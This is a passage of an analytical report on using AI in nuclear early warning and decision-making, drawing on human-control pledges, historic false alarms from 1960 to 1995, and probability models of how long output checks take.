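Changes to targeting doctrine may matter more for human judgment than any of these. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. Currently, a person initiates an action. The revision describes future systems in which AI would initiate it while a person monitors, and it suggests that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human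 is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true now, since the revision describes a possible future. But if AI initiated actions, they could start without anyone's agreement, and the person monitoring would have to notice an error in time to stop them.

So far, the published measures have mostly reduced repetition and waiting for signatures. Dropping a second safety review of identical equipment probably loses little. Cutting the number of testers is more worrying. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would reduce funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If testers miss faults they would otherwise have found, operators will have to check outputs for them, possibly during an alarm. Even if having fewer testers saves months in peacetime,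 those checks could leave a leader with minutes less to decide during an attack.

### What governments have promised about human control

Most of the standing rules that governments have published are promises to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions. These promises sound alike but cover different parts of the process. Herbert Lin collects several of them in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

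The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States used almost the same phrase in a paper for that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, but pledged "human control and involvement" instead. The word "informing" matters most for decision time because it seems to cover the people who assess a warning before the President hears about it.

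The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is narrower. According to the Chinese government, they stressed the need to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons." That phrase would not prevent either country from automating every step before the decision.

Congress took another approach in the defense authorization law for fiscal 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from the command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of" the President's decisions. These protections apply mainly after the President has decided. The section also refers favorably to using AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets the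 section as allowing AI in early warning in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved stronger language in June 2026 for the fiscal 2027 law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." It would also write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and create a record of failures and near misses. It would not ban AI in nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

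The draft had not become law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House had passed its own version, the Senate had not taken up the committee's, and staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire.

| Statement | Warning and advice | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
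| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| British-French-US paper, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| US law, fiscal 2025 | AI welcomed in early warning | Assumes that the President decides | Covered |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | Not in the nuclear clause | Covered | Not in the nuclear clause |

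The statements that cover the most are also the easiest to withdraw. The Nuclear Posture Review is policy, which a later administration can replace. The Biden administration repeated its promise in the guidance that accompanied National Security Memorandum-25, but NSPM-11 rescinded that guidance. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may contain a replacement. Section 1638 remains law, but Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise the safeguards and did not define what would compromise them.

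International talks have concentrated on other weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention since 2014, and that 58 states had endorsed an American declaration on responsible military AI by November 2024. The UN talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so an agreement would not necessarily cover software used to warn a President that an attack is under way.

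A promise about "informing" would add no delay at present, because people at NORAD already assess warnings. It would add delay only compared with fully automating their work. In the time budget, an instantaneous AI assessment would give the President 18 minutes instead of 15 against the long-range missile, and four instead of two against the submarine missile. Those are the largest gains a government could get from automating the assessment, and a leader facing the submarine attack would badly want the extra two minutes.

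### A human decision with nothing to check

Lin describes a hypothetical case in which an AI-enabled system with no people in it processes satellite and radar data, interprets it, and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader then decides. This satisfies a requirement for a human in the loop, since a person must order any launch, but the leader can base the decision only on what the system has provided.

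More time would help little. A President with 18 minutes could reread the recommendation and ask for the confidence score and an explanation, but all the answers would come from the same software and data. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), and a President who has never seen the system fail may be especially prone to this.

Even an expert standing beside the President couldn't tell whether an output was right by looking inside the software. Lin explains that a machine-learning system stores what it has learned as a vast set of numbers, and people generally can't work out from them why it reached a conclusion. They can recognize a bad output only by comparing it with something they know to be true. A useful output check therefore needs evidence that hasn't passed through the system, such as a radar operator's own screen.

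Lin's example is the American false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the data that sensors would produce in a real attack. Lin argues that an AI integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, and that only someone who could look beyond the data could have realized it was not. But an AI that received its data directly from the radar sites, instead of through the computer with the tape, would have had no attack to report. An engineer would have had to anticipate the problem to connect it that way, and a later mistake could always enter at another point.

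Promises of human control can fail in the same way. Lin notes that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warning or only making the final decision. He prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment." These aren't exactly defined either, but they at least raise the question of what the human is supposed to do.

### How much time is adequate

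Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky:

- Mistakes would have minor consequences.
- Commercial users are pursuing something similar, so there is experience to draw on.
- People have adequate time to review the output.
- They can compare the output with a clear truth.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- There is some way to limit the damage if the AI fails.

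He does not combine them into a score, because they measure different things. The more conditions a use meets, the more likely it is to make sense.

Lin illustrates adequate time by comparing two ways of using AI to choose targets. Planners who use AI to help select targets in advance can examine each recommendation before anyone acts on it, but when the AI selects targets in real time, there may be no time to review them thoroughly. Lin does not say how many minutes would be enough, and no single number could be right for every case.

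If a check takes c minutes and the staff would have spent w of them waiting anyway, the review adds a delay of c − w minutes. There is adequate time if the leader can still make a considered decision after that delay is subtracted from the time budget.

If the President needs at least five minutes to decide, the two-minute check in the earlier examples leaves enough time against the long-range missile but not against the submarine missile. It leaves ample time if the President can wait to retaliate with surviving submarines. The software and the check are the same in each case, so whether an aid passes Lin's test depends on the weapons and the plans for using them. Lin argues more generally that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command and control without considering the country's nuclear posture.

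A sensor-fusion aid, which combines satellite and radar reports into one picture, does poorly on some of the other conditions. A mistake could have enormous consequences because nobody can recall a missile after launch. The aid does better on truth, because investigators can establish afterwards whether there was a launch, though they may never be sure what a foreign government intended. Designers can satisfy the separation condition by keeping the original satellite and radar displays in use, which also lets staff check the aid against them.

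### What a year of testing can save

Suppose the Space Force is considering such an aid. It shortens assessment by a minute, which in the submarine example gives the leader three minutes instead of two. But it sometimes makes the mistake Marsh described, showing one missile as two because the satellite and the radar disagree about its position. Until someone fixes this, officers must spend a minute comparing tracks by telephone whenever the aid reports an attack, so the leader again has only two minutes.

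Suppose engineers spend a year testing the aid first. They find that nearly all the double counts happen when a missile is near a radar's horizon, and they correct the software. They then test it on a year of recorded data they did not use to make the correction. At the Space Force's rate of about 6,500 potential missile events a month, that is about 78,000 events, and the aid double-counts none of them. The officers can stop comparing tracks, and the leader keeps the third minute.

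The year of testing did not shorten the leader's decision time. The leader had two minutes to decide without the aid, and would also have had two with an untested aid that needed a one-minute check. The Space Force could have fielded the untested aid without the check and given the leader three minutes right away, but the leader might then have based the decision on a count of twice as many missiles as there were.

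A test without errors is less reassuring about a rarer and more serious error, such as reporting an attack when there is none. If the test covers a year's worth of events, the usual 95 percent confidence limit still allows a true rate of up to about three errors a year. Officers could tolerate three double counts a year, most of them during other countries' test launches, but not three false reports of attack. To show that the aid would produce fewer than one false report in ten years, the engineers would need about 30 years of data without an error, or some 2.3 million events.

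They could simulate the events instead, and would have to for a large nuclear attack, since no recording of one exists. But a simulated attack contains only what its designers thought an enemy would do, so they would not learn from it how the aid handles a new kind of decoy, or a training tape that someone has loaded by mistake.

A test result applies only to the version the engineers tested, so it doesn't cover later updates. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates, but the directive doesn't apply to warning aids. The Space Force could adopt its own standing rule that officers go back to comparing tracks after every update until engineers have tested the new version. The leader would lose the third minute during the weeks of testing.

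Even with the tested version, someone should ask the radar crew whether they see anything on their own screens. This takes much less time than comparing tracks. If it takes ten seconds, the leader has two minutes and 50 seconds to decide, and might learn that the attack exists only in the computer.

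## What people did with the time in past nuclear alarms and crises

On November 9, 1979, American officers saw a massive Soviet attack on their screens, checked the satellite and radar data, and found no attack. No known nuclear false alarm has led to a launch. Some ended because people had a second source of data, and others partly because someone thought the reported attack made no sense. Software could have supplied the second source of data more easily than it could have made that judgment.

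### The simulated attack of November 1979

The best record of the 1979 alarm is the account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded it for Carter to read. (William Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser.)

Simulated attack data had entered NORAD's warning computer, which automatically sent a false warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The officers at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated and began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors, and within a minute their officers noticed that this data did not match NORAD's warning. The warning satellites and radars were working and had detected no missiles, although NORAD's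 display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way.

The Pentagon's duty officer had meanwhile called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call. The third level includes the President. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the participants judged that there was no attack, so nobody called Carter.

Marsh allowed 12 minutes for a submarine missile's flight and at least three to launch in reply, so a six-minute assessment would have left at most three minutes to reach Carter and let him decide. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the assessment took eight minutes, which would have left at most one. The figures may differ because Brown measured to the point when the conference reached its conclusion, and the foundation to NORAD's formal assessment.

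Accounts also differ on what the forces did. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) also reports that the bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for the nuclear forces. He had reason to reassure the President, but his account is probably the better evidence because he gave it in a top-secret memo within two weeks of the event.

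It is doubtful that a technician caused the false alarm by loading a training tape by mistake. The U.S. Space Force describes a scheduled test of new warning software on an offline backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. The National Security Archive considers the tape story a distortion of how that test data got onto the live display. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

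The best-known story about the alarm may be about a different night. Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he waited for Odom to confirm the launch. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say the other warning systems showed nothing.

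Gates connects this with the exercise tape, but he may have combined two alarms, because several details fit the alarm of June 3, 1980, better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and a faulty chip was replacing zeros with 2s, which could easily have produced a figure of 2,200. The National Security Archive has since put the number of missiles on the 1979 screens at 1,400, and it quotes Odom as having monitored the June conference call.

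Whichever night it was, Brzezinski's wait served as an output check and delayed the call to the President. If the attack had been real, Carter would have had fewer minutes to decide. Because the alarm was false, the delay did no harm and removed a chance for him to make a terrible mistake.

### The chip that turned zeros into twos

On June 3, 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed what followed in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

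The command's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Then the display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. A little later the display showed intercontinental missiles instead, and later still the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The cause was a failed chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message reporting zero missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could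 not see the error.

Starting the engines was a good use of the time, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape a real submarine attack. With the crews ready to take off, the officers could keep checking the alarm without losing the bombers if it proved real. Hart and Goldwater defended the order on those grounds, and pointed out that many more steps remained before the bombers would be sent to their targets.

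Such steps are reversible, but an enemy may notice them. Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers who detected an American alert might start their own, and whether the Americans might then react to that. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

A false alarm can also use up time needed to respond to a real attack, because confusion can continue after the threat has been ruled out. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater worried that officers still looking for the source of the false data might have responded badly to a real attack just afterwards.

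NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on June 6 the false attack warning recurred. Bomber crews started their engines again. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, Congress's auditors, lists a threat assessment conference on that day too, but Odom's White House memo from that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), describes the incident as contained below that level.

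Strategic Air Command then changed its standing rule that the duty officer alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. The officer would now normally compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the force. This output check was short because both displays were already in the room.

### Would an AI have believed the 1979 data?

Brown's account contradicts part of Lin's argument that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have believed the 1979 alarm. The simulated data entered NORAD's computer, but the satellites and radars still correctly showed no attack. The officers could find the mistake from sensor data alone, as long as it had not passed through that computer.

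An AI that received only the output of NORAD's computer would probably have treated the alarm as real, as Lin expects, but if it had also received the direct data, it would have had two contradictory reports.

Even so, it might have chosen the wrong one. If its designers had trained it on simulated wars in which radars often break down or come under attack, it could have learned to treat a radar that reported nothing as damaged, and kept reporting the missiles. To avoid that, it would have needed information on whether the radar was working, which the officers had in 1979.

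An aid designed to monitor its data sources would record which machine each message came from, whether each sensor was healthy and whether anyone was running a test. In 1979 it could have shown the command director that only one computer was reporting an attack and that the satellites were healthy and had detected nothing. It might not have been able to explain why, since Hartinger's investigators couldn't either, but the officers judged the attack false in minutes without knowing the cause.

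Such an aid would have suited the 1980 alarm even better. The officers had to make some of their three comparisons by telephone, whereas software could have made all three almost instantly, provided it received the displays of several command posts as well as the sensor data.

Mistakes of this kind seem fairly common. Brown called the 1979 NORAD alarm a "freak incident", but *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes two similar ones on the Soviet side. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the system to a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and the computer reported a missile attack from China to every higher command center, including the General Staff's. An army command center called off the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact.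 In March 1979, a radar system processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as if it were real. Counting the NORAD alarm, test or training data produced three false reports of an attack in less than two years.

An aid that monitored its sources could have caught all three if the computers had labeled the data as tests. Letting the aid replace the separate data links would be less safe. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, only the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radar sent data straight to all four command posts. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. If an AI combined all the data into one picture and sent the command posts only that picture, none of them could catch an error in it the way officers did in 1979.

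Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, points out that requiring a satellite and a radar to agree does not prevent false alarms that start outside the sensors, such as the one caused by a faulty chip at NORAD in 1980. The satellites and radars agreed that there was no attack, which helped because officers could see this on a display that the chip did not affect.

### When the sensors had detected something

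Monitoring the data sources would have helped less when a working sensor detected a real object that was not a missile. On October 5, 1960, the new American radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet attack, with a certainty of 99.9 percent according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015). The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the Moon.

In the usual account, NORAD's acting commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. His intelligence chief said Khrushchev was in New York, at the United Nations, and Slemon concluded that the Soviets were unlikely to attack the country he was in. The story appears in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular-history article, so the dialogue may have been embellished.

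The timing is even less certain. The National Security Archive reports only that people quickly understood the warning to be false. Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organization, reproduces a passage from a 1973 book that says this took twenty minutes and that crews fueled missiles. Radars like the one at Thule gave about 15 minutes' warning. If the book is right, any real missiles should have landed before people realized the warning was false, and the absence of explosions would have shown them that it was.

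A program that combined radar data would not have taken account of Khrushchev's visit, even though it was in the newspapers. A much simpler program could have used the Moon's position to ignore its echoes. A radar signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, compared with about a fiftieth of a second for a missile 3,000 kilometers away. But someone would first have had to anticipate that the radar would detect the Moon.

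A similar, much less famous alarm occurred on October 3, 1979, when one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) informed Brzezinski of this the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Under the procedures, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and Brown into a conference call, but he considered this and held off.

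According to GAO, another part of NORAD, the Space Computational Center, tracked every man-made object in orbit and predicted where falling ones would come down. An AI aid that compared the radar's report with the center's catalog might have identified the rocket body in seconds.

### Petrov's two checks

On the night of September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service nine months earlier reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command center. His crew tested the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They also looked for visual confirmation in the satellite's picture and saw none. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

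If Petrov had relied on the first check, he would have had more reason to believe the alarm. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. The equipment was not broken, so an AI that looked for broken equipment would have found nothing wrong, just as Petrov's crew did. An AI that analyzed the picture separately might have found the discrepancy, although the picture and the alarm came from the same satellites.

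Petrov also had reasons that were not in the data, according to Podvig. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, that the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and that such a new system might well be wrong. Designers could program an AI to doubt small attacks, but if an enemy first fired a few missiles to destroy command centers, the AI, like a person, might still doubt the warning when the missiles landed.

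Podvig considers the danger of nuclear war somewhat exaggerated, although many people believe Petrov prevented one. The first alarm had apparently traveled automatically to the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there considered acting on it. Petrov's report helped, but his superiors would probably have recognized the alarm as false without it.

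Soviet procedure also gave Petrov's crew time to check the warning. Podvig writes that the leadership could at most have responded to a warning by sending a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order but was not itself a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Soviet response deadline in the time budget therefore came after impact, so the crew could spend a few minutes checking with little risk of delaying a response past the deadline.

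The Soviets had chosen to wait partly because their warning was so poor. They had no radars far enough forward to detect missiles early, and satellites could confirm an attack but would not add much time to decide. They also planned to retaliate against relatively few targets. One document indicates that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, which would still be enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

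### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya on January 25, 1995, at about 06:24 UTC, to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket was much larger than any launched from Andøya before. It flew toward the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometers, in view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Barrett reports that it apparently looked like a submarine-launched missile on the radar. By all indications, the warning system raised an alarm.

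President Boris Yeltsin said the following day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a communications terminal called Cheget, to confer with his military leaders. Descriptions of the event as one of the closest approaches to nuclear war are based on this claim. Podvig doubts that he used it. No disinterested source with knowledge of the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials showed Yeltsin how his worked the day after. Even if he did use it, the strongest step he could have taken was to send the preliminary command, and there is no account of him doing so.

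Without a reliable account of what happened in Moscow, it is hard to measure how much time was used or left. It is also unclear what ended the alarm. The most likely explanation for the alarm is that Norway's advance notice of the launch never reached the radar operators. An AI at the radar site would not have had the notice either unless someone had entered it. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

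| Alarm | Evidence against an attack | Did it come from outside the alarming system? | Would an AI aid have had it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Khrushchev was in New York | Yes | Only with access to news or intelligence |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | From outside the faulty computer, but within the warning system | Yes, with direct sensor data |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Sensors showed nothing, and displays disagreed | From outside the faulty equipment, but within the warning system | Yes, with direct sensor data and several posts' displays |
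| Soviet satellites, 1983 | No visual confirmation, and too few missiles | The picture did not, but Petrov's reasoning did | The picture, but not necessarily the reasoning |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Norway's notice of the launch | Yes | Only if somebody had entered the notice |

### Six days in October 1962

President Kennedy had far more time in the Cuban missile crisis, because no missile was in the air. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba on October 14, 1962. Analysts identified them the next day, and Kennedy learned of them on the morning of October 16. He kept the discovery secret until his television address on the evening of October 22, which gave him and his advisers more than six days to decide what to do.

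On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers leaned toward bombing. In White House recordings from that day, Kennedy treats an air strike on the missiles as the least he would do, and much of the discussion is about whether to also bomb other targets or invade. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, suggested a naval blockade that evening.

The blockade gained support as the advisers worked out what might follow a strike. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and attorney general, and George Ball of the State Department compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Others expected the Soviet Union to retaliate against Berlin. By October 18 most of the group favored a blockade, but some changed their minds again the next day, so the advisers split into groups that each wrote out one plan in detail and criticized the other. President Kennedy chose the blockade on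 October 20. The next day, the general who would have commanded the air strike told him that even a large strike was not certain to destroy all the missiles.

In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that he probably would not have chosen as prudently if he had needed to act in the first 24 hours. Robert Kennedy wrote in *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis, that a decision made in a day would have been very different and much riskier. Both men had an interest in presenting their deliberations as wise, but the recordings support them, because they show that the President was inclined toward a strike on the first day. Nobody can know whether a strike would have led to nuclear war, but Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, and Kennedy's advisers did not know this.

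The six days gave Soviet crews more time to work on the sites, and some of the missiles became ready to fire before Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to remove them. If the news had leaked on the second day, Congress and the public might have demanded an immediate response. Secrecy gave Kennedy more time to decide, much as a hidden submarine does for a leader under attack.

Modern image-recognition software might have found the missiles within minutes of receiving the photographs, saving most of a day. But the advisers spent nearly all their time choosing a response, and better photographs would not have made that choice for them. The extra time would have been useful if they had used it to deliberate longer, but dangerous if Kennedy had simply decided sooner, while he still preferred to bomb.

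A crisis can also produce alarms that leave only minutes to respond. According to the National Security Archive, the Cuban crisis included false warnings, some involving NORAD, that hardly anyone knew about for years. Political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes one from October 28, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came into view, and NORAD established that the report was false only after the predicted impact time had passed without an explosion.

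People dismiss an alarm more readily in calm times. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the skepticism in November 1979 to the low tension between the superpowers. In a crisis, an officer could not use Petrov's argument that an attack was unlikely. Barrett adds that weaker alarms become dangerous in a crisis if the staff cannot resolve them before the leader has to decide. A five-minute check may therefore be safe in an ordinary week but too slow during a crisis.

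### Learning from alarms that ended well

Since no known alarm has led to a launch, the same record can support opposite conclusions. Brown told Carter that the warning system was "fundamentally sound" and that it corrected errors before they became dangerous. Hart and Goldwater wrote that no one could say the United States had been close to nuclear war in June 1980. But GAO officials, testifying to Congress about the false warnings in 1985, said American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

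The senators and the auditors may both be right. Bombers could have taken off too early, a premature reaction, without coming close to starting a war. The auditors also thought the system needed better management, while Brown was responsible for the system.

Sagan thinks luck played a larger part than officials admit. The National Security Archive summarizes his argument that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been much more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been worse. Either could plausibly have happened. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and one of them seemed for a while as though it might reach the United States, which led to a threat assessment conference. If that launch had coincided with the false alarm from the faulty chip, the officers could not have dismissed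 the alarm on the grounds that the sensors had detected nothing.

Five famous alarms without a launch are statistically compatible with a chance of launch as high as 45 percent per alarm. The record is even weaker evidence of safety than that figure suggests, because if one of the alarms had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study them. But the famous alarms were a small share of the total. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in the eighteen months to June 1980, about two a week. Only four alarms in that period went to the second level, and none went to the third. The staff had a lot of practice in recognizing false alarms, though very few of those looked like a mass attack.

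The record is more useful for showing engineers which checks worked, since they can learn this without knowing how close anyone came to launching. Direct sensor data exposed the false attacks of 1979 and 1980, but a test of the equipment failed to expose the one in 1983. After 1979, NORAD built a site for testing software separately from the live warning system. After 1980, it added a display of the messages it was sending and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like a report of an attack.

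These repairs deal with faults that have already occurred. The June 1980 alarms came seven months after the training-data alarm and had an unrelated cause. Brown warned Carter that another unrelated malfunction might someday cause another alarm. Podvig does not think the Soviet and Russian record can show whether institutions there learned from their mistakes, because documents are scarce and secrecy keeps one part of the nuclear forces from learning about problems in another.

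The old alarms are also a poor guide to what would happen if countries planned to launch sooner. Podvig thinks much of the reason Soviet false alarms ended harmlessly was the decision to wait for explosions before retaliating. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks Russia's actual procedures have probably changed little, but that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. Blair believes American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when the option to launch while under attack became part of war planning.

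The record contains almost no evidence about the opposite mistake, treating a genuine alarm or order as false. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent the command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Of about thirty centers, only one obeyed, and the others recognized the order as an error. They were right, but the same response to a genuine order would have been a mistake at nearly every center.

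## Whether a check catches an error in time

Attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will raise mostly false alarms, so an output check during an alarm will usually have an error to find. But the check must find the error before the response deadline, and the officers might have found it themselves in the minutes the check took.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose a sensor watches for missiles on ten million occasions, and an attack is under way on 100 of them, or one in 100,000. The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other occasions. It will detect 99 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so any given alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how often to expect a nuclear attack, but any very small rate would lead to much the same conclusion.

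A second sensor that is equally accurate and makes errors independently of the first would confirm 98 of the 99 attacks and repeat only about ten of the false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is 98 in 108, or about 91 percent.

If the second sensor shares the first one's fault, perhaps because both send their data through the same broken computer, it will repeat all 10,000 false alarms, and the chance that an alarm means a real attack will still be 1 percent. Most real pairs of sensors probably share some faults but not all. If only 1 percent of the first sensor's false alarms come from a fault that also affects the second, about 110 false alarms will appear on both. The chance that an alarm from both sensors means a real attack is then 47 percent, compared with 91 percent if they shared no faults. Engineers would gain more by finding the shared fault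 than by halving the errors of either sensor.

An alarm is also more likely to be real when an attack was already more likely. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the chance that a single alarm from the first sensor is real rises to about 50 percent. NORAD once gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites and radars, and needed only two of the three for a high-confidence assessment, according to an account by Blair quoted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). In the example above, however, a sensor alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, while the crisis multiplies them by only about 100. A false alarm from one satellite during a crisis could therefore have reached the President labeled "high confidence" when the chance of an attack was no more than about 50 percent.

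Blair also wrote that in a crisis, NORAD could count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. A broken radar could then have helped to confirm a warning that it would have given reason to doubt in peacetime.

### Alarms that outlast the deadline

Most false alarms are harmless because officers resolve them quickly. In 1984, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey modeled the ones that take longer, using a computer simulation and queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting times. As Marsh describes the model, an accidental nuclear war begins when officers take longer to resolve a false alarm than they have left to use their missiles before losing them. A single twenty-minute alarm could start a war even if a hundred two-minute alarms did no harm.

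The political scientist Michael Wallace, working with Crissey and Sennott, concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986) that there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless the superpowers adopted launch on warning, and that both probably expected to adopt it in a serious crisis. If the superpowers did so, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

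The chance that at least one check finishes too late during a crisis can be high even if no single alarm is very dangerous. In 1983, NORAD called 255 conferences to evaluate possible threats, or about 21 every 30 days. If each conference in a 30-day crisis had only a 3 percent chance of running past the deadline, the chance that at least one would do so is roughly even.

Marsh objected that Sennott and Crissey had counted all such conferences as false alarms. The number had risen from 43 in 1977 partly because the sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. Of the 999 conferences in those seven years, only six led to the next level, a threat assessment conference. She also objected that retaliation in the model was automatic once time ran out, which left out the people who would have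 to order it. This is a good objection to the model as a forecast of war, but the chance of reaching the deadline with an unresolved alarm is still worth estimating because the President would then have to guess.

In her own estimate, Marsh assumed one serious false alarm a year. If the United States launched on the report of a single kind of sensor, a President would have to decide whether to launch about once a year. If it also required confirmation from the other kind, that decision would arise only when two independent false alarms overlapped for at least three minutes, the time needed to launch. For intercontinental missiles, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first, which she calculated would happen about once in 19,467 years.

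This number depends almost entirely on the sensors failing independently. If one serious false alarm in a hundred came from a fault that affected both kinds of sensor, a President would face a confirmed false alarm about once a century. A single AI aid that combined satellite and radar data could introduce such a fault, even if it made false alarms from each sensor rarer.

### How much a check must catch

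An output check can take time away from the officers' other work on an alarm. Suppose they have the same chance of resolving a false alarm in every minute they work on it, and take τ minutes on average. The chance that it is still unresolved after D minutes of decision time is e^(−D/τ), where e is about 2.718. If τ is two minutes and D is six, 5 percent of false alarms will still be unresolved at the deadline.

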